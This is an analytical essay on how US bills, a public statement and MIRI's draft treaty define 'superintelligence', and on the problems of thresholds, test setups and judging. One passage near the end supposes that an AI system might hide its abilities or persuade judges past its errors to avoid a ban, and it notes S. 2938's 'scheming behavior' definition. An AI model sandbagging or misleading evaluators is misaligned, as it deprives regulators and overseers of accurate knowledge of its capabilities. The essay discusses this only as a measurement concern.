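The bill also bans systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", so a system can be illegal without being superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says the bill defines these as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the capacities to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological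 weapons, and to modify the system's own functions.

This list could admit more trivial cases than the definition of superintelligence does. A poker program deceives people whenever it bluffs. If the bill's wording doesn't limit the kind of deception, possessing that program could be a crime.

Reason argues that the ban would cover current frontier models, because the sponsors' September press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". That description isn't the legal test, and a court would have to decide how much of the research a system must automate to fall under the ban. But the criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, so a developer who misjudges an unclear term could face prosecution without having meant to break the law.

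Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. That bill would avoid comparing machines with humans, but it would still need to define recursive self-improvement, a term the existing bill uses once without defining.

#### Overbreadth and the case for an early ban

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and might accept a temporary pause, but he opposes this bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) calls a permanent ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and warns that it would leave the United States behind. He also thinks the bill reflects a naive view of how hard it is to measure AI. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that a ban would mean giving up medical breakthroughs and higher productivity. Even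 the Alliance for Secure AI, which credits the sponsors with taking the danger seriously, wants a more measured approach.

Sanders compares AI development to racing towards a cliff, where the driver has to brake before the edge. Some employees of AI companies agree. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told Cappelletti that the most likely result of the current path is an existential catastrophe. People who believe this have no reason to oppose the ban just because it covers systems that are still harmless.

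This defence works better for the pause than for the definition. The bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and the pause would end once a new federal department had enough staff and clear rules. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. If its definition covers ordinary models, they would stay illegal unless Congress changed the law, even if they were shown to be safe.

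Marcus prefers a proposal by Aguirre that compares new systems with existing AI. Developers could keep building narrow tools and systems "significantly below the current frontier" in software development, hacking and autonomy. Anything with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy would need an independent authority's approval. A system just above the frontier would have to pass a safety review, a much milder consequence than a permanent ban. But the frontier would move whenever the authority approved a stronger system, so the proposal alone wouldn't stop a long series of small steps. It also doesn't specify how to combine intelligence, generality and autonomy into one quantity.

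### Three other wordings

Hawley and Blumenthal (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, propose a testing programme in the US Department of Energy. Their bill, S. 2938, defines superintelligence by three characteristics, all of which a system must have or be easy to modify to have:

- It can let a device or software work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" towards broad objectives in open-ended environments.
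- It can let a device or software "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It can let a device or software potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

Requiring all three conditions excludes the poker program, a calculator and a brilliant system that only answers questions. It doesn't exclude a machine that only matches people, and words like "potentially" and "plausibly" make the third condition easy to meet. Another Senate bill, S. 2604 (text on Bill Sponsor), defines AGI in nearly the same words as the second condition.

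The loose definition does little harm in S. 2938 because no penalty depends on it. Developers must take part in the programme if they train a system with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a violation costs at least $1 million a day. Officials use the definition of superintelligence only to know what to look for when they advise Congress.

The Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal from October 2025, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The word "significantly" excludes a machine that outscores humans by only one point. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the statement as calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until scientists broadly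 agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. An appeal can leave the exact meaning of "significantly" to later negotiation, but a prosecutor enforcing a law could not.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The draft defines superintelligence by what it could do, as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors wouldn't have to test for that ability, because the draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

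| Text | Humans to beat | Tasks | Lead | What triggers legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, summary | Not specified | A broad range | None; a tie is enough | The definition, the warning signs and, for the pause, training compute |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Not specified | Most | None; a tie is enough | Training compute |
| Statement on Superintelligence | All humans | Essentially all | "Significantly" better | Nothing; it is an appeal |
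| MIRI's draft | None | None | Enough to destroy humanity | Mainly training compute |

The word "superintelligence" needs a definition in legal text because its everyday use is changing. In September 2026, President Trump said that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, Roll Call reported. Later that month, the US standards agency NIST updated its web page *Super intelligence* (2017), which now uses the term as a heading for the agency's AI work in general. A contract or regulation that used the word without defining it could therefore apply to ordinary AI, such as a spam filter.

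### Too early or too late

A law whose threshold is too low applies at once to products that millions of people use, and the government must either shut them down or ignore its own law. If the threshold is too high, the first system to cross it may already be able to do the damage that the law was meant to prevent.

The right place for the line depends on how much AI improves between tests. Suppose systems become dangerous when they are 60 points ahead of the best human, and each new model is up to 25 points better than the last. If the line is at 40, a legal model could be 39 points ahead and its successor 64. The regulator would find out only after the dangerous system existed. To prevent this, the line must be no higher than 60 − 25 = 35. If tests can also underestimate a model by 5 points, it must be no higher than 30.

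Now suppose nobody knows where the danger starts, and it could be as low as 30 points above the best human. The same calculation puts the line at 30 − 25 − 5 = 0, which is the same as requiring only that the machine be smarter than the best human. The legislator then has good reason to include the one-point machine, even though it is harmless. If the jumps were 40 points instead of 25, the line would be 15 points below the best human, and the law might well cover models already on sale.

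Much of the dispute over the Sanders-Casar bill can be traced to how near people think the danger is and how large they expect the steps towards it to be. Critics who believe the danger is remote, or that progress comes in small steps, think the bill's threshold is absurdly low. Supporters who believe the danger is near and expect large jumps would deliberately set it that low. Their argument justifies covering harmless systems that are one step away from dangerous ones, but not the poker program, which is far from dangerous.

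Thresholds for training compute help with timing because a developer knows before training starts roughly how much compute a model will need. But they don't measure ability, so they can also cover a large but narrow system, such as a weather model. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in just over two years, so a fixed threshold would gradually exempt more capable systems. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

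### Test conditions and judges

The same AI can meet or miss a score threshold depending on the software around it. In November 2026, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. A law that applied to systems scoring at least 90% would cover Astra with the adapted setup but not with the standard one. The gap of almost 30 points is also larger than the 20-point margin in earlier examples.

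The right score to use depends on the purpose. A regulator worried about danger should use the higher one, because someone with access to the model could build a similar setup. The two Senate bills partly address this by including systems that people can "easily" modify, though neither the Sanders-Casar summary nor S. 2938 defines "easily". Someone comparing several models should use the standard setup, since otherwise the result may reflect how much work each company put into adapting the software. A forecasting question has to name the setup in advance, or both sides of a bet can claim to have won.

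Judging is harder when the work is better than anything people can produce. People can still check some of it without understanding how the machine reached its answer. A computer can check a formal proof, engineers can load a bridge until it breaks, and researchers can test a prediction by running the experiment. But organisers have to rely on human opinion to judge a legal strategy or a novel.

Unreliable judges make a large lead look small. Suppose judges compare two pieces of work without knowing who produced them, and pick the better one 70% of the time. A machine whose work is better every time will win only 70% of the comparisons. One whose work is better 80% of the time will win 62%. If the definition requires a machine to win 75%, no machine can pass. The judges cause this ceiling effect, and a harder set of tasks wouldn't remove it.

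Judges can also make mistakes in the machine's favour. A system may write so persuasively that they miss its errors, or it may hide what it can do when a high score would get it banned. S. 2938 includes hiding true capabilities in its definition of "scheming behavior". A regulator can't assume, as a forecaster usually can, that developers want their systems to do well, because under a ban both the developer and the system might have a reason to fail the test.

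### A worked definition

A question writer could combine these choices by asking when an AI system will first do better work in one working day than three leading specialists do in ten, for at least 18 of 20 kinds of cognitive task. The table gives the choice made for each of the six parts.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Forecasting when a company could buy work from a machine that is far beyond what a small expert team can do |
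| Comparison class | Three people from the top 1% of the relevant profession, working together for ten working days |
| Problem class | 20 kinds of cognitive work drawn by lot from a published list of occupational tasks, with 20 new tasks of each kind |
| Scale | The number of tasks on which expert judges prefer the system's work, without knowing who did it |
| Margin | The specialists get ten times as long, and the system must still win at least 15 of 20 tasks in at least 18 of the 20 kinds |
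| Test conditions | One attempt, no human help and up to $60,000 of computing per task for the system, with the same setup throughout; for the specialists, any tool released before 2020 |

The margin works only if extra time improves the specialists' work, so before any AI takes part, the organisers run a pilot in which some teams get one day and others ten. They keep a kind of task only if judges prefer the ten-day work in at least 18 of 20 comparisons. Noughts and crosses fails this test because nobody plays it better after ten days. So does any task on which the judges can't tell good work from excellent work. The organisers draw replacements until they have 20 kinds of task.

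The pilot ties the size of the lead to a measured difference between humans. A system that barely beats the ten-day teams is still far ahead of equally skilled people who had one day. Judges may run programs, build prototypes and check proofs, so they don't have to rely on how convincing the work sounds.

The pass mark also protects against luck. A system as good as the ten-day teams would win half the comparisons on average, so it would have a 2% chance of winning 15 of 20 in any one kind of task and practically no chance of doing so in 18 kinds. A system that wins 75% of comparisons on average would pass the test about 0.6% of the time, and one that wins 85% would pass about 85% of the time. The number of tasks is fixed, so nobody can add more to reduce the required lead to almost nothing.

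At $2,000 a day for each specialist, the ten-day teams would cost $60,000 per task, or $24 million for all 400 tasks. The pilot would cost at least another $26 million. That is expensive for a forecasting question, but far cheaper than a contest against an entire research field.

Here is how the trivial cases fare.

| Case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The one-point machine | Probably fails | In one day it does slightly better than the best person would, but it faces three specialists with ten days |
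| A new smartest human | Fails | She is not an AI system |
| Copies of all the record holders, running 1% faster | Probably fail | The extra speed gives each copy about five more minutes in an eight-hour day |
| A large company | Fails | People do the work |
| A firm of 1,000 copies of expert-level AI | May pass | It does up to 1,000 expert-days of work against 30, if the work divides and each copy costs no more than $60 a day |
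| A calculator | Fails | It can do almost none of the tasks |
| A machine that ties with people at everything, plus a calculator | Fails | Ties don't count, and arithmetic is at most a small part of the work |
| A person with a better tool | Fails | The system must work without human help |
| An ordinary AI with excellent software | Passes only if its work is good enough | The test treats the AI and its tools as one system |
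| Watson with a vast library | Fails | Finding facts faster isn't enough to complete most of the tasks |
| A program that plays simple games perfectly | Fails | The pilot removes tasks with no room for improvement |

The one-point machine would probably fail, but it could pass because the best person in the world may be far better than three other people from the top 1%. In some branches of mathematics, that person might do more in a day than the team could do in ten. The machine would need such an advantage in at least 18 kinds of work, which seems unlikely, but the organisers could check by inviting a few record holders to join the pilot. If the record holders often beat the ten-day teams in a single day, the teams need stronger members or more time.

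The firm of 1,000 copies is deliberately included because a company buying the work would care about the result. A machine that does in a day what specialists can't do in ten has a large lead, even if each copy is only as good as one expert. Someone interested only in the quality of thought could let the specialists continue until their work stopped improving. That would exclude systems whose only advantage is speed, but it would cost much more.

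The definition has gaps. The pilot removes conversation and other tasks that people can't do better with more time, so a system could pass while being bad at conversation. It could also pass while failing at two kinds of work, even if those two matter a great deal. And if computing gets cheaper, $60,000 will buy more copies, so a system that would have failed in 2027 could pass in 2030 without having improved, which is the right result for a question about what companies can buy.

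The question also needs a rule in case nobody pays for the test. It could name five referees and a date, such as the end of 2035, when they would vote on whether any existing system would probably have passed. A system that wins 14 of 20 tasks in three kinds still fails, but the organisers should publish its scores so readers can see how close it came.

A legislator shouldn't copy this definition into a ban. A system could design a biological weapon or break into a power grid long before it outperformed expert teams at 18 kinds of work, and the ban wouldn't apply until the system had passed that test.
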